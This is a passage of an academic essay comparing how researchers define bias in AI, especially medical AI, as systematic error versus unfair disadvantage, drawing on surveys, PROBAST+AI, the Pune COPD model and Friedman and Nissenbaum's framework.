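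Most participants, mainly clinicians and regulators, thought that bias was a problem. A small group from all roles accepted that AI was biased but did not think this raised any new ethical concern. One entrepreneur replied, "what, and doctors aren't biased?", and a screening manager pointed out that one can at least measure an algorithm's biases. Another small group denied that bias was a problem in medicine, or in Australia, where Aquino and colleagues are based. This group included developers, entrepreneurs and screening managers, but no regulatory or legal experts. Aquino and colleagues do not say how many people held each view.

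A clinician who denied there was bias argued that a rib fracture is a rib fracture whatever the patient's colour. A developer said that the pathology samples he or she worked with did not reveal what the patient looked like. Both were looking for bias in the image, whereas the critics were mostly talking about results. A model that uses clear scans can still serve some patients badly.

Aquino and colleagues reply that the deniers are factually wrong. They cite a skin cancer classifier that was trained mainly on images of light-skinned patients and was about half as accurate on the lesions of African Americans. This example refutes a general denial, but it does not quite answer the point about ribs, since skin colour is visible in a photograph of skin. Their evidence about radiology is a better answer. In the United States, members of racial minorities disproportionately go to hospitals with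 poorer imaging equipment and fewer specialists to interpret the scans. So even if ribs do not differ between groups, the images and diagnoses that a model learns from can differ.

Participants also disagreed about who should act. Some developers and entrepreneurs said they had no duty to correct the bias because it was unintentional. This makes sense if bias is a culpable error, as it was for the sociologists Hammersley and Gomm, but not if it is a fault in a system's results, which someone has to fix regardless of who caused it. Among those who wanted action, some, mainly developers and data scientists, thought the responsibility lay outside science and technology. One of them said that the technical answer was to have enough samples from every group, but that getting those samples was not a technical matter. Others, from various roles, thought everyone involved shared the responsibility.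 Aquino and colleagues agree, relying on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's argument that people can be responsible for what they ought to have known or controlled, even when they are not to blame.

People tended to suggest remedies that matched their jobs. Clinicians, developers and researchers proposed measures such as validation tests and synthetic data, while regulatory and legal experts added patient engagement and legal action. One clinician wanted researchers to limit their claims to the kinds of patients they had tested, for example by reporting that an algorithm is good at reading the chest X-rays of white men over 70.

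The third disagreement was over data on social identity. A few participants, mostly researchers and developers, wanted to leave out race and similar characteristics, because an algorithm that gave ethnicity much weight would favour or disfavour certain groups. A more mixed group wanted to include them, partly so that health services could see whom they were failing to reach. A regulatory expert in this group worried about surveillance, because training facial recognition on more dark-skinned faces might make it more accurate, and the police could then use it more aggressively against the same people. Many others were undecided, often because identities do not fit into neat categories; one regulatory expert, for example, claimed ten different backgrounds.

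These interviews cannot show how common each view is, because Aquino and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, newsletters and direct invitations, and did not ask everyone every question. They also report that participants understood "bias" differently depending on their expertise, despite efforts to clarify the term, so some who disagreed about whether AI was biased may have been talking about different things.

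In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British study, health workers and developers mostly connected bias with unrepresentative training data. A biomedical scientist described a program that under-read certain cell abnormalities in minority populations. A doctor described one that detected typical tumours but missed rare ones, probably because its training data included too few of them.

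Medical papers also differ in what they mean by bias. *Understanding artificial intelligence in critical care*, a guide for intensive-care doctors, defines it as systematic error in a study, much as Schlesselman's textbook did. *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, a review of 22 studies, found social bias in 21 of them and technical bias in 16. A review about equity is likely to include studies concerned with social bias, so these figures do not represent medical AI as a whole.

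### Papers that do not define bias

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) noticed the lack of definitions in research on language technology. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, they read 146 papers on bias in systems that process written text. Of these, 16 per cent gave a vague reason for the work or none, and 32 per cent had no apparent ethical concern and often focused on performance instead. Even papers with a clear motivation often did not explain which behaviour was harmful, how, to whom and why.

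Researchers have used the term "racial bias" for different kinds of findings, including these three. The first concerned word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. Names associated with African Americans lay closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans did. In the second, programs that rate the emotion in a sentence gave different scores depending on which of these groups the name in the sentence was associated with. In the third, programs that detect offensive language rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. The first two findings concern how a system treats names in a text, while the third concerns how it treats the people who wrote the text.

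Blodgett and colleagues also compared the harms that papers mentioned with those they measured. They distinguished allocational harms, in which a system distributes things such as jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which a system demeans a group or ignores its existence. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Researchers might warn that biased embeddings could affect hiring, for example, but measure only the embeddings.

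Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, repeated the exercise with 189 papers from four leading venues over ten years. They report that 155 (82 per cent) did not define bias. Of these, 61 gave examples instead and 94 gave only a mathematical measure.

This figure depends on whether a measure counts as a definition. One of the 94 papers measured gender bias in image search as the difference between the numbers of pictures of each gender, divided by a suitable total. If a search returns 70 pictures of men and 30 of women, and the total is all 100 pictures, the bias is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4. The formula specifies a manifestation, the groups concerned and an equal split as the standard. It omits the source of the bias and any reason why an unequal split is harmful. If such formulas count as definitions, only the 61 papers with examples (32 per cent)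 lack a definition.

It is unclear whether authors have improved at defining bias since 2020. Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that explicitly referred to Blodgett and colleagues' advice when defining bias. But they give conflicting figures for how many of the papers without definitions are recent: 94 of 155 in the abstract and 74 of 136 in the introduction.

A smaller survey, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025), had a more favourable result. Of the 20 papers from 2025 that it covered on cultural bias in language models, only five had no concrete definition. Twelve identified the direct stakeholders vaguely or not at all, and nine gave clear ethical reasons for calling something bias. The survey was a single author's course project, and its criterion was generous, since one of its examples of a good definition only describes which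 job interviews the researchers compared. The gap between Bhandari's 25 per cent and Ghosh and Wilson's 82 per cent may therefore be due more to different criteria than to differences between the papers.

### One word for two measurements

Papers that do specify a measure can still mean different things. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, examined 415 papers on bias and fairness and found two manifestations under the same name. Write Y for the correct answer, Ŷ for the model's prediction, and A for a characteristic such as sex, with a and a′ as two of its values. A model has the first kind of bias if its performance differs between groups:

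d(Ŷ, Y | A = a) ≠ d(Ŷ, Y | A = a′)

Here d is any measure of performance, such as accuracy. A model has the second kind if its predictions depend on the group:

P(Ŷ | A = a) ≠ P(Ŷ | A = a′)

The second formula does not contain Y, so checking for this kind of bias does not require knowing which predictions were correct. Face recognition that makes more mistakes with women shows uneven performance, and a bank that approves a larger share of men's applications shows dependence.

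Li and colleagues showed with artificial data that a model's accuracy can differ between groups when its rate of positive predictions does not, and vice versa. In one test, the model made positive predictions for 33.3 per cent of each group, but was 100 per cent accurate for one and 65.3 per cent for the other. In another, it was 86 per cent accurate for each group, but made positive predictions for 35.9 per cent of one and 64.6 per cent of the other. A researcher who measured only accuracy would call the first model biased and the second unbiased, while one who compared only the rates of positive predictions would conclude the opposite.

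Of the papers Li and colleagues reviewed, 253 addressed uneven performance and about 280 addressed dependence, and some addressed both. Authors often confused the two. Some tried to remove dependence but justified their work by citing uneven accuracy in face recognition. Li and colleagues suggest the confusion is partly historical, because people first worried about human decisions that depended on race or sex, and only later about models that worked better for some groups than others.

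What researchers mean by bias also varies by field. In some fields, they may consider a prediction biased because it depends on sex. In face recognition, a prediction of who someone is naturally depends on sex, so researchers look for differences in accuracy between the sexes instead.

The same difference may explain part of the dispute over identity data in Aquino and colleagues' interviews. Someone who wants to remove ethnicity from the data is trying to prevent predictions from depending on it, while someone who wants to record it may be trying to check whether the model works equally well across ethnic groups, which requires knowing each person's ethnicity.

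### How far the three elements reach

Arias-Duart and colleagues claimed only a tendency among definitions, so the variety of usage is consistent with their finding. But it limits that finding to definitions concerned with harm. The constant in a neural network and a useful preference in a search harm nobody, so their definitions need not mention affected people. Even the distortion in MRI scans, a real fault with a source and a manifestation, can be defined without mentioning a patient.

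Like Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei, other reviewers usually exclude these meanings from the start. Blodgett and colleagues discarded papers on inductive bias and media bias, and Li and colleagues left out selection bias and sampling bias. Ghosh and Wilson excluded biases unrelated to human identity or opinion, such as a model's tendency to favour items in a certain position. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* considered only the meanings that relate to human beings. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* went further and left the word "bias" out of its search because the word was too ambiguous. These choices are sensible for a review of fairness, but they remove most of the variety that Jarrahi and colleagues found.

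Even when people are concerned with harm, they often mention only some of the three elements. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024) reports interviews with nine people who had entered a competition to get biased content out of generative AI. The main themes in their answers were a lack of representation of some group, which is a possible source of bias, and stereotypes or prejudice against a minority, which is a manifestation together with the people affected. The surveys of published papers found similar gaps, especially about who is harmed. The three elements therefore describe what authors tend to include when they define bias, but many do not define it.

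The elements reappear in advice to researchers. Jarrahi and colleagues recommend that authors state where a bias comes from, how it manifests and which stakeholders it may affect, along with six other points. Blodgett and colleagues ask authors to say which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. This advice shows that researchers find the elements useful, which fits the explanation that the elements recur because they serve practical purposes, but it is not evidence that people already use the word "bias" this way.

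Both sets of advice also go beyond the three elements. Blodgett and colleagues ask authors to explain why the behaviour is harmful, and Jarrahi and colleagues ask them to say whether they regard bias as error, discrimination or both. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, describe "biased" as shorthand for "biased relative to" a standard that goes unstated. They argue that a law or a benchmark can supply this standard when a system makes decisions, but that nothing does when people use a language model for general writing or conversation.

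## Bias as systematic error

Some writers on medical AI define bias as statisticians and medical researchers do. They call a model biased if its predictions differ from the truth in a consistent direction. Whether this treats anyone unjustly is, in their view, a separate question to be settled afterwards.

### Error first, fairness afterwards

Koçak and colleagues define bias as a systematic gap between prediction and truth. They count such errors as bias whether or not they are intentional and whether they harm all patients or only some. Their glossary has 18 entries for kinds of bias, including "demographic bias", which means systematic errors that fall disproportionately on people of a certain age, gender or ethnicity. It has a separate entry for "algorithm fairness".

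Two of their invented examples show how broad the definition is. In the first, radiologists labelling mammograms concentrate on malignant masses and mark too few benign calcifications, so the resulting tool overlooks calcifications in any patient. In the second, a model trained mostly on abdominal scans of younger people has trouble recognising diverticulosis, a bowel condition common in old age. The second error mainly affects older patients, but the definition counts both as bias because both are systematic.

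Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021), in *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, separate error from injustice more explicitly. Writing for people who work on health in poorer countries, they define algorithmic bias as a systematic error or an unexpected tendency to favour one outcome over another. They describe it as a mathematical consequence of an algorithm and its data, "independent of ethics". In a second step, people judge whether the bias is fair according to laws and ethical principles, which vary from place to place.

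On this view, a bias can be acceptable. Fletcher and colleagues describe a model from Rwanda that detects infected surgical wounds in photographs. It worked reasonably well for dark-skinned women and would probably do badly for lighter-skinned women elsewhere. Fletcher and colleagues consider this bias tolerable if clinics use the model only for the patients it suits and its developers document the limitation.

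A project in Pune, India, illustrates the two steps. The researchers trained a model to help general practitioners detect chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) from a questionnaire and a simple breathing test. Its AUC was 0.936 for women and 0.885 for men. To test whether the sex ratio in the training data caused this gap, they varied the share of women from 50 per cent down to 12.5 per cent and trained the model 1,000 times on each mix. Accuracy hardly changed. Smoking was a more likely cause, since about 55 per cent of the men smoked and none of the women did, which made the women more alike and easier to classify.

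The analysis up to this point did not require a definition of fairness. The researchers then adopted equality of odds, which requires a model to correctly identify the same share of sick people in each group, and likewise the same share of healthy people. They adjusted the threshold for a positive result to meet this criterion. Accuracy came to about 89.2 per cent for both sexes, slightly worse than before for women. The cause of the difference remained, because the men still smoked and the women did not. Fletcher and colleagues describe this as enforcing fairness in the presence of bias, which makes sense only if fairness and the absence of bias are different things.

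The paper is not entirely consistent, because its abstract defines bias as a systematic tendency to favour one demographic group over another, which would exclude the mammogram example. But even the abstract treats fairness as a further choice.

### Risk of bias in prediction research

Medical researchers already check for systematic error with the risk-of-bias assessment that Cochrane's reviewers apply to clinical trials. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) published a version, *PROBAST+AI*, for models that predict a diagnosis or a future illness. It replaces a 2019 tool, and they decided its contents through three rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting.

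Assessors first state what the model is for and whether the study develops a model, evaluates one, or both. They then answer 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation, across four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The questions include whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset, whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors, and whether the researchers kept the training data out of the test data.

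Answers range from "yes" to "no", with further options for missing information and questions that do not apply. Assessors use the answers to rate each domain, and then the whole study, as low, high or unclear. A "no" is a warning, but it does not automatically make the rating "high". Assessors rate a model's evaluation for risk of bias but its development for concern about quality. Moons and colleagues make this distinction because they think bias requires a true value to depart from, and one cannot speak of a model's true performance while it is still being built.

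Their "bias" is therefore an error in the estimate of how well a model performs, whereas for Koçak and colleagues it is an error in the model's predictions. If scans of the same patients appear in both the training and test data, a study might report an AUC of 0.85 for a model whose true AUC is 0.70. Another model might overestimate every patient's risk by 5 percentage points. A careful study that accurately reports this error has a low risk of bias, although the model is biased in Koçak and colleagues' sense.

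PROBAST+AI has no separate domain or rating for fairness. Moons and colleagues say that they have embedded fairness throughout the questions, and they leave the details to the explanatory notes. None of the 34 questions mentions fairness or names a social group. The question about representative data is the most clearly connected to fairness, since testing a model on few old patients may give a misleading idea of how well it works for old patients in general. But a study that accurately reported that a model works badly for women could apparently still be rated at low risk of bias.

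The glossary also defines "algorithmic bias", but by a different standard, in wording almost identical to Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's. The same document therefore uses "bias" for both a departure from the true performance and an unjustifiable inequality. Moons and colleagues add that the ultimate test of algorithmic bias comes when a model is in daily use.

Reviewers have applied the tool differently. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* counted a domain as high risk if the answer to any question was "no" or "probably no", which is stricter than the official guidance. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes a similar rule for evaluation. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the 2019 tool, partly because many older studies did not report details such as precautions against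 data leakage, so ratings from the newer version would have reflected poor reporting more than demonstrated bias. Even a well-founded "high" rating does not measure the size of the error in a study's figures.

### The case for the definition

Defining bias as error is attractive mainly because people can then check for bias. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) checked for bias under ideal conditions, by planting it themselves. They generated 2,002 artificial brain scans, about half with a simulated disease. They then added a second, irrelevant deformation to 70 per cent of the diseased brains and 30 per cent of the healthy ones, and trained a neural network to detect the disease.

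The network apparently learned to treat the irrelevant deformation as a sign of disease. When the deformation was close to the diseased region, the network caught 93.9 per cent of the disease cases among brains with the deformation and 73.5 per cent among those without it. The same network, trained on the same simulated brains without the deformation, caught 85.4 and 86.5 per cent in the two groups. Reweighting the training scans to offset the imbalance brought the rates to 84.3 and 84.7 per cent.

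These groups of brains have no race, sex or social class, so researchers can identify the network's systematic mistake without a theory of justice. Such mistakes are harder to identify with real scans, because researchers do not know every irrelevant feature that a model might be using. They can still measure the errors if the recorded diagnoses are right.

A second advantage of defining bias as error is that people who disagree about justice can still agree about a model's errors. Fletcher and colleagues describe three common definitions of fairness, which a model cannot satisfy all at once unless it is perfectly accurate or the condition is equally common in both groups. Because the choice among them depends on local law and values, treating bias as unfairness could make the Pune model biased in one country and unbiased in another, even with the same patients and predictions. Under the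 error definition, doctors in both countries can accept the same figures and argue separately about what to do.

The definition also covers errors that are not specific to any group. For example, after a hospital replaces its scanners, the images may no longer relate to diagnoses as they did in the training data. Koçak and colleagues call this concept drift and count it as a source of bias. It could make predictions worse for every patient, and someone who only compared groups might miss it.

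### Two models with 5-point errors

Suppose that a clinic has two groups of 100 patients, A and B, and that everyone's true risk of a heart attack in the next ten years is 18 per cent. Model 1 predicts 23 per cent for group A and 13 per cent for group B. Model 2 predicts 23 per cent for everyone. Model 1's average error is

(100 × 5 + 100 × (−5)) / 200 = 0

and Model 2's is 5 points.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
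|---|---|---|
| Error in group A | +5 | +5 |
| Error in group B | −5 | +5 |
| Average error | 0 | +5 |
| Difference between the groups' errors | 10 | 0 |

If doctors prescribe a drug to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 20 per cent, Model 1 leads them to treat everyone in group A and nobody in group B, although all the patients have the same actual risk. Model 2 leads them to treat all 200 patients, even though none has an actual risk that high.

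If bias is the average error over all patients, Model 1 is unbiased. This is hard to accept, because the model is wrong about every patient, and anyone who knows a patient's group can predict the direction of the error. If bias is a difference between groups, Model 2 is unbiased, even though it leads to twice as many unnecessary prescriptions.

Both models can count as biased under Koçak and colleagues' phrase "all or some patients", but only if systematic error within one group is enough. The statistical formula for a model's predictions supports this reading because it compares the average prediction with the truth separately for each kind of patient. Model 1's positive and negative errors cancel out only when averaged across the two groups. A definition of bias as systematic error therefore has to specify whose errors to average.

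When the groups differ in size, the average error can be zero even if the error for the smaller group is much larger. For example, if 90 per cent of patients are in group A and a model overestimates their risk by 1 point but underestimates the risk of the other 10 per cent by 9 points, the average error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

### Errors hidden in an average

Critics can object that this is how unfair models escape notice. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, point out that researchers usually evaluate clinical models on the whole population. A model can do well overall and still perform poorly in a subgroup, a problem known as hidden stratification. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites chest X-ray algorithms that systematically missed disease in under-served populations as evidence that acceptable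 overall performance can hide such a bias.

In Stanley and colleagues' experiment, the planted bias raised the network's overall accuracy from 84.8 per cent without the irrelevant deformation to 87.7 per cent with it, because the deformation was more common in diseased brains. A hospital that compared the two networks by accuracy alone would have chosen the biased one.

Defenders of the definition can reply that researchers should measure errors by subgroup. Koçak and colleagues recommend comparing a model's output across groups of patients, for example by sex or age, and the researchers in Pune did so. This answers the objection, because errors can be systematic within a subgroup as well as across the whole population.

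But the researchers must look at the errors themselves as well as the differences between them. Calibration-in-the-large parity, one of the measures that Matos and colleagues reviewed, compares groups by how far the average predicted risk differs from the actual rate of the outcome. Model 1 fails this test by 10 points, while Model 2 passes with no difference between the groups.

Measuring bias by subgroup also takes a lot of data. If researchers divide 3,000 patients by sex, five age bands and six ethnic groups, they get 60 subgroups of about 50 people. If the true risk is 18 per cent, the observed rate in a subgroup of 50 has a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82 / 50), or about 5.4 points, so a 5-point bias in one subgroup would be hard to tell from chance. This weakens the claim that people can check for bias, but it doesn't count against the definition, since an error can exist without anyone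 being able to detect it.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers also have to decide which subgroups to compare, and they choose sex or ethnicity over blood type or birth month largely because of what they and the law consider important. Deciding which type of error to avoid involves values too. Fletcher and colleagues give the example of a clinic testing for strep throat, which may prefer to avoid false negatives because the disease is common and antibiotic treatment is routine. With an HIV test, the priority may be to avoid false positives because of the stigma and distress they cause. Fletcher and colleagues say that people need to identify legal and ethical principles before they decide how to balance the two types of error.

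The number of measures makes the choice harder. Matos and colleagues found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies, and only one concerned clinical utility, which is whether the benefits of acting on a model's predictions outweigh the harms. The same model can look fair by one measure and biased by another. For example, the researchers in Pune compared men and women by AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. Adding 5 points to everyone's predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged, so AUC could not reveal an error like Model 2's.

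Researchers must also decide how large an error has to be before it matters. Few models are exactly right on average, and with enough data researchers could detect an error of a tenth of a point.

The best reply is that values influence what people choose to measure, but not the result. City officials test the water for lead because they care about residents' health, but the amount of lead is still a matter of fact. Similarly, researchers may compare men and women because they care about equality, but their concern doesn't change what they find.

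Koçak and colleagues mention a possible "detriment" to patients, which gives Arias-Duart and colleagues some reason to find a value judgement in the definition. But people who disagree about justice can usually agree that missing a tumour is bad for the patient. The definition needs some idea of harm, which is much less controversial than a theory of what groups owe one another.

The reply works well for a single measurement. Fletcher and colleagues say that whether a model overestimates group A's risk by 5 points is independent of ethics, and this is right. The reply works less well for the verdict that a model is unbiased, because that verdict implies that the researchers have checked the errors and groups that matter. A hospital that calls a model unbiased after comparing men with women has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that it need not compare rural patients with urban ones.

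## Bias as unfair disadvantage

Fletcher and colleagues measured a model's errors first and then judged its fairness. Other authors include unfairness in the definition of "bias", so by their definition even a very inaccurate system is not biased if it treats nobody unfairly. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out this position in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996).

### Systematic and unfair

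Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. In their account, discrimination is unfair if the system denies people something good, or gives them something bad, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. In their example, a program that advises a bank on credit has reasonable grounds for giving low ratings to people who have repeatedly failed to pay their debts. It is biased if it gives people low ratings for having ethnic surnames, because a surname has no bearing on creditworthiness.

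For Friedman and Nissenbaum, bias must be both systematic and unfair. Suppose a random glitch corrupts a single credit record, and the applicant, who happens to have an ethnic surname, gets a low rating. The rating is unfair to that applicant, but they call it random error rather than bias because the next glitch is no more likely to affect someone with a similar name. They also describe an error that was systematic but not unfair. In the 1991 Gulf War, a software error made the Patriot missile system's tracking of incoming missiles less precise the longer the system ran. They trace the deaths of 28 Americans at Dhahran to this error, but they do not call it bias because it involved no unfairness.

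"Bias in Computer Systems" sorts biases into three types by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from individuals, such as a client who writes personal racial prejudices into the specifications for loan software. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. For example, if a hospital uses a random-number generator to decide who gets a scarce drug, a flaw in the generator might favour people near the end of the database. Emergent bias appears only when people use the system, often because they differ from the users its designers had in mind. For example, a cash machine with long written instructions disadvantages customers in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read.

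Bias under this definition does not require a prejudiced person or a disadvantaged social group, as the drug lottery shows. The same software can also be biased in one neighbourhood and not in another, as with the cash machine.

### Three moral tests

Three of the definitions that Arias-Duart and colleagues collected also build in unfairness, but each does so differently.

Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei count unequal effects as bias when there is no justified reason for them. Suppose a bank's past decisions show more rejections for women, and differences in credit scores or late payments do not explain the gap. An algorithm trained on those decisions will treat gender as relevant to credit risk and repeat the pattern. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei give no general account of what justifies an inequality, but one of their examples implies that saving money does not. In that example, an algorithm designed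 to keep costs down showed adverts for science and engineering jobs to men more often because women were more expensive to reach. They call this gender-based discrimination. Their definition also omits Friedman and Nissenbaum's word "systematically", so, read literally, it would include random glitches.

Hanna and colleagues keep both conditions but refer to favouritism or prejudice in the system. Prejudice is normally an attitude, and software has none. The word must therefore mean either the attitudes of the people whose decisions the system learned from, or a pattern that would count as prejudice in a person, such as giving someone a lower score because of their surname.

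Panch and colleagues count an algorithm as biased if it makes existing inequities worse. Applying this definition requires comparing inequities before and after the algorithm is introduced, which the other two definitions do not require.

These tests can give different results for the same system. Arias-Duart and colleagues cite research showing that women in pain received less effective relief and fewer opioids than men, but more antidepressants and mental health referrals. Suppose that doctors give adequate relief to 80 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women with the same degree of pain. Engineers train a model on these decisions and partly correct it, so it recommends adequate relief for 80 per cent of men and 65 per cent of women. The remaining 15-point gap has no good reason behind it and still reflects the doctors' prejudice. But the model has halved the inequity, so it is not biased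 by Panch and colleagues' definition.

Conversely, an AI tool can widen a gap between groups even if it is equally accurate for everyone who gets it and nobody involved is prejudiced. Dankwa-Mullan (2024), in *Health Equity and Ethical Considerations in Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Health*, discusses AI tools that detect diabetic eye disease. If mainly well-funded clinics use them, or mainly insured patients benefit, groups in which the disease may be more common go without them. As a hypothetical example, doctors without such a tool might catch the disease in time in 80 per cent of insured patients and 60 per cent of uninsured ones. If the tool raises the first figure to 90 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, the gap grows from 20 to 30 points.

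Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, defend what they call affirmative algorithms, which learn from diverse data and work better for traditionally disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones. Such algorithms are unfair by the standard fairness metrics. Grote and Keeling accept that the algorithms' decisions may be unfair but argue that using them can still be permissible.

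| System | Unequal without a justified reason? | Unfair favouritism or prejudice? | Compounds an existing inequity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain model that halves the gap | yes | yes | no |
| Eye-disease tool used mainly in well-funded clinics | yes, unless ability to pay is a good reason | not in the model | yes |
| Faulty lottery for a scarce drug | yes | only if favouritism needs no motive | no |
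| Model that works better for a disadvantaged group | depends on whether reducing inequality is a good reason | depends on the same question | no |

A model can pass Panch and colleagues' test while preserving an existing inequity. One that exactly reproduced the doctors' 30-point gap would pass because it would not compound the gap. Elsewhere in their article, however, they worry about algorithms that merely reflect the world's biases but do so on a huge scale and without proper oversight.

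### Health equity

Panch and colleagues' concern with existing inequities resembles the definition of health equity that Arias-Duart and colleagues use, which Paula Braveman and Sofia Gruskin proposed in 2003. Braveman and Gruskin define health equity as the absence of systematic differences in health, or in its main social causes, between socially advantaged and disadvantaged groups, where social advantage means wealth, power or prestige. An inequity puts people who are already socially disadvantaged at a further disadvantage in their health.

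Braveman and Gruskin wanted a definition that researchers could use for measurement. The World Health Organization, as quoted in *Measuring health equity in the ASEAN region*, defines equity as the absence of "unfair, avoidable or remediable differences" among groups. A researcher using the WHO wording may have to decide which differences are unfair before measuring any, whereas one using Braveman and Gruskin's can compare richer patients with poorer ones straight away. Their definition still involves a moral judgement, because they chose wealth, power and prestige as the differences that matter.

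Their definition applies to health, whereas an AI developer usually measures predictions. *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era* connects the two by extending the definition to the quality of care. It argues that equal access to health services will not make health more equal unless everyone can get good services. If a diagnostic model is part of the service, lower sensitivity for poor patients is an inequity in the quality of their care.

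But equal sensitivity may not be enough for equal health. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rich people and 200 of 1,000 poor people have a disease. A model with a sensitivity of 80 per cent in both groups performs equally well for each by that measure, but it misses 20 rich patients and 40 poor ones. *Stigma in Practice*, a paper on the barriers to health that fat women face, quotes Braveman and Gruskin's practical version of equity, which includes designing processes to bring the health of disadvantaged groups closer to that of others. This is a stronger demand than Panch and colleagues', since a system can avoid compounding an inequity without reducing it.

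### Whether every definition contains a moral judgement

Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that biased outcomes are more than technical errors, because all four definitions in their table imply that they are "undesirable, unjust, or detrimental". But these adjectives are not equivalent. A hospital power cut is undesirable and detrimental to the patients, but it need not be unjust to any of them.

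One way to check the argument is to remove the value word from each definition, which changes what counts as bias in all three. Without "unfair", Hanna and colleagues' definition would cover an emergency department's program that systematically favours the sickest patients. Without the mention of a justified reason, Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's would cover the bank that prefers reliable payers. If Panch and colleagues had written "differences" instead of "inequities", their definition would include algorithms that widen differences nobody objects to.

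The only such word in the fourth definition, by Koçak and colleagues, is "detriment". Removing it changes the definition very little, because almost any systematic error in reading scans could harm a patient. A detriment can also be the same for everyone. If a scanner's software became less precise the longer it ran, much as the Patriot system did, that would be bias under Koçak and colleagues' definition but not under Friedman and Nissenbaum's.

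"Error" is a value word in the sense that a model ought not to make errors. But a thermometer also ought to show the right temperature, and people don't consider a faulty thermometer unjust. So the argument works for three of the four definitions. The fourth supports only the weaker claim that bias can be bad for someone.

Even if all four had contained a judgement about justice, this would show how authors use the word, not how they should. Fletcher and colleagues, who apply legal and ethical principles to fairness but not to bias, could accept the finding and still recommend keeping bias and fairness separate.

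### The case for including unfairness

The definition fits what most people mean when they complain about bias. A woman who hears that her hospital's software is biased against women will assume that someone has wronged her, and she would be puzzled to learn that the bias might be harmless. Ordinary usage varies, since people also talk about biased dice, but they seldom say that a system is biased *against* someone unless they mean that it is unfair.

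Including unfairness in the definition also explains why bias matters. Any useful model makes some systematic errors, and most are too small to deserve attention. If bias were only systematic error, a developer who found it would need a further reason to remove it. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, bias is always unfair, which is already a reason to remove it. They proposed judging computer systems by freedom from bias as well as by reliability, accuracy and efficiency, which would add little if bias were only a type of inaccuracy.

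The strongest argument for the definition is that it directs attention to institutions as well as code. In the eye-disease case, every prediction might be correct, so an engineer looking for errors would find nothing to fix. The unfairness comes from decisions about which clinics get the tool and who pays for it. Dankwa-Mullan can include these decisions because she describes AI bias as a matter of design that makes a system's decisions *or use* unfair.

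Panch and colleagues warn that framing bias as a technical issue will produce an engineering solution. In their view, the inequities that distort the data also determine who falls ill, who gets care and who survives. They therefore want governments to set standards of fairness, regulate algorithms and deal with the social biases that algorithms uncover. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei also consider how people respond to a system's results. A prejudiced recruiter may cite a biased recommendation to justify an unfair decision, while another recruiter may notice the bias and stop using the system.

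Someone who defines bias as error can recommend all the same reforms in the name of fairness, so the advantage of defining bias as unfair disadvantage is practical. If a hospital makes its data scientists responsible for "bias" and the word covers only errors, the hospital may never ask anyone to look at where it has installed the software.

### Who decides what is unfair

Critics object that a definition containing "unfair" is incomplete until someone defines unfairness. "Unreasonable", "inappropriate" and "without a justified reason" do not help much, because they need defining too. Two auditors could agree on every figure for the pain model and still disagree on whether it is biased.

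Panch and colleagues concede that no overall measure of fairness is widely accepted, so evaluation is ultimately qualitative and can be influenced by the evaluators' own implicit biases.

The objection does not show that the definition is useless. Courts decide whether people have been negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care, without a formula for "reasonable". People with very different theories of justice will also agree on clear cases, such as the credit program that penalises ethnic surnames. Researchers who define bias as error have to make value judgements too, when they choose which groups and errors to examine.

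Disagreements about what is unfair are harder to settle than disagreements about which groups to compare. Researchers can report the errors for every group, but they can't settle whether ability to pay is a good reason for unequal care by doing so. People also disagree about which theory of justice to use. Anyone who uses the definition in an audit should therefore state which inequalities would count as justified before looking at the results.

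Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, partly answer this with the philosopher Rainer Forst's "right to justification". Forst holds that relations between people must be ones that can be adequately justified to those involved. This principle would identify who is owed the reason in Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's definition. Lower advertising costs might satisfy the company, but the women who never saw the job adverts have little cause to accept them as a justification. People may still disagree, since a justification that satisfies one patient may not satisfy another.

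### Errors that harm everyone

A second objection is that the definition misses errors that are bad for everyone. The Patriot error is the extreme case, and a milder one is the heart-attack model that overestimates every patient's risk by 5 points and leads doctors to prescribe a drug that nobody needs.

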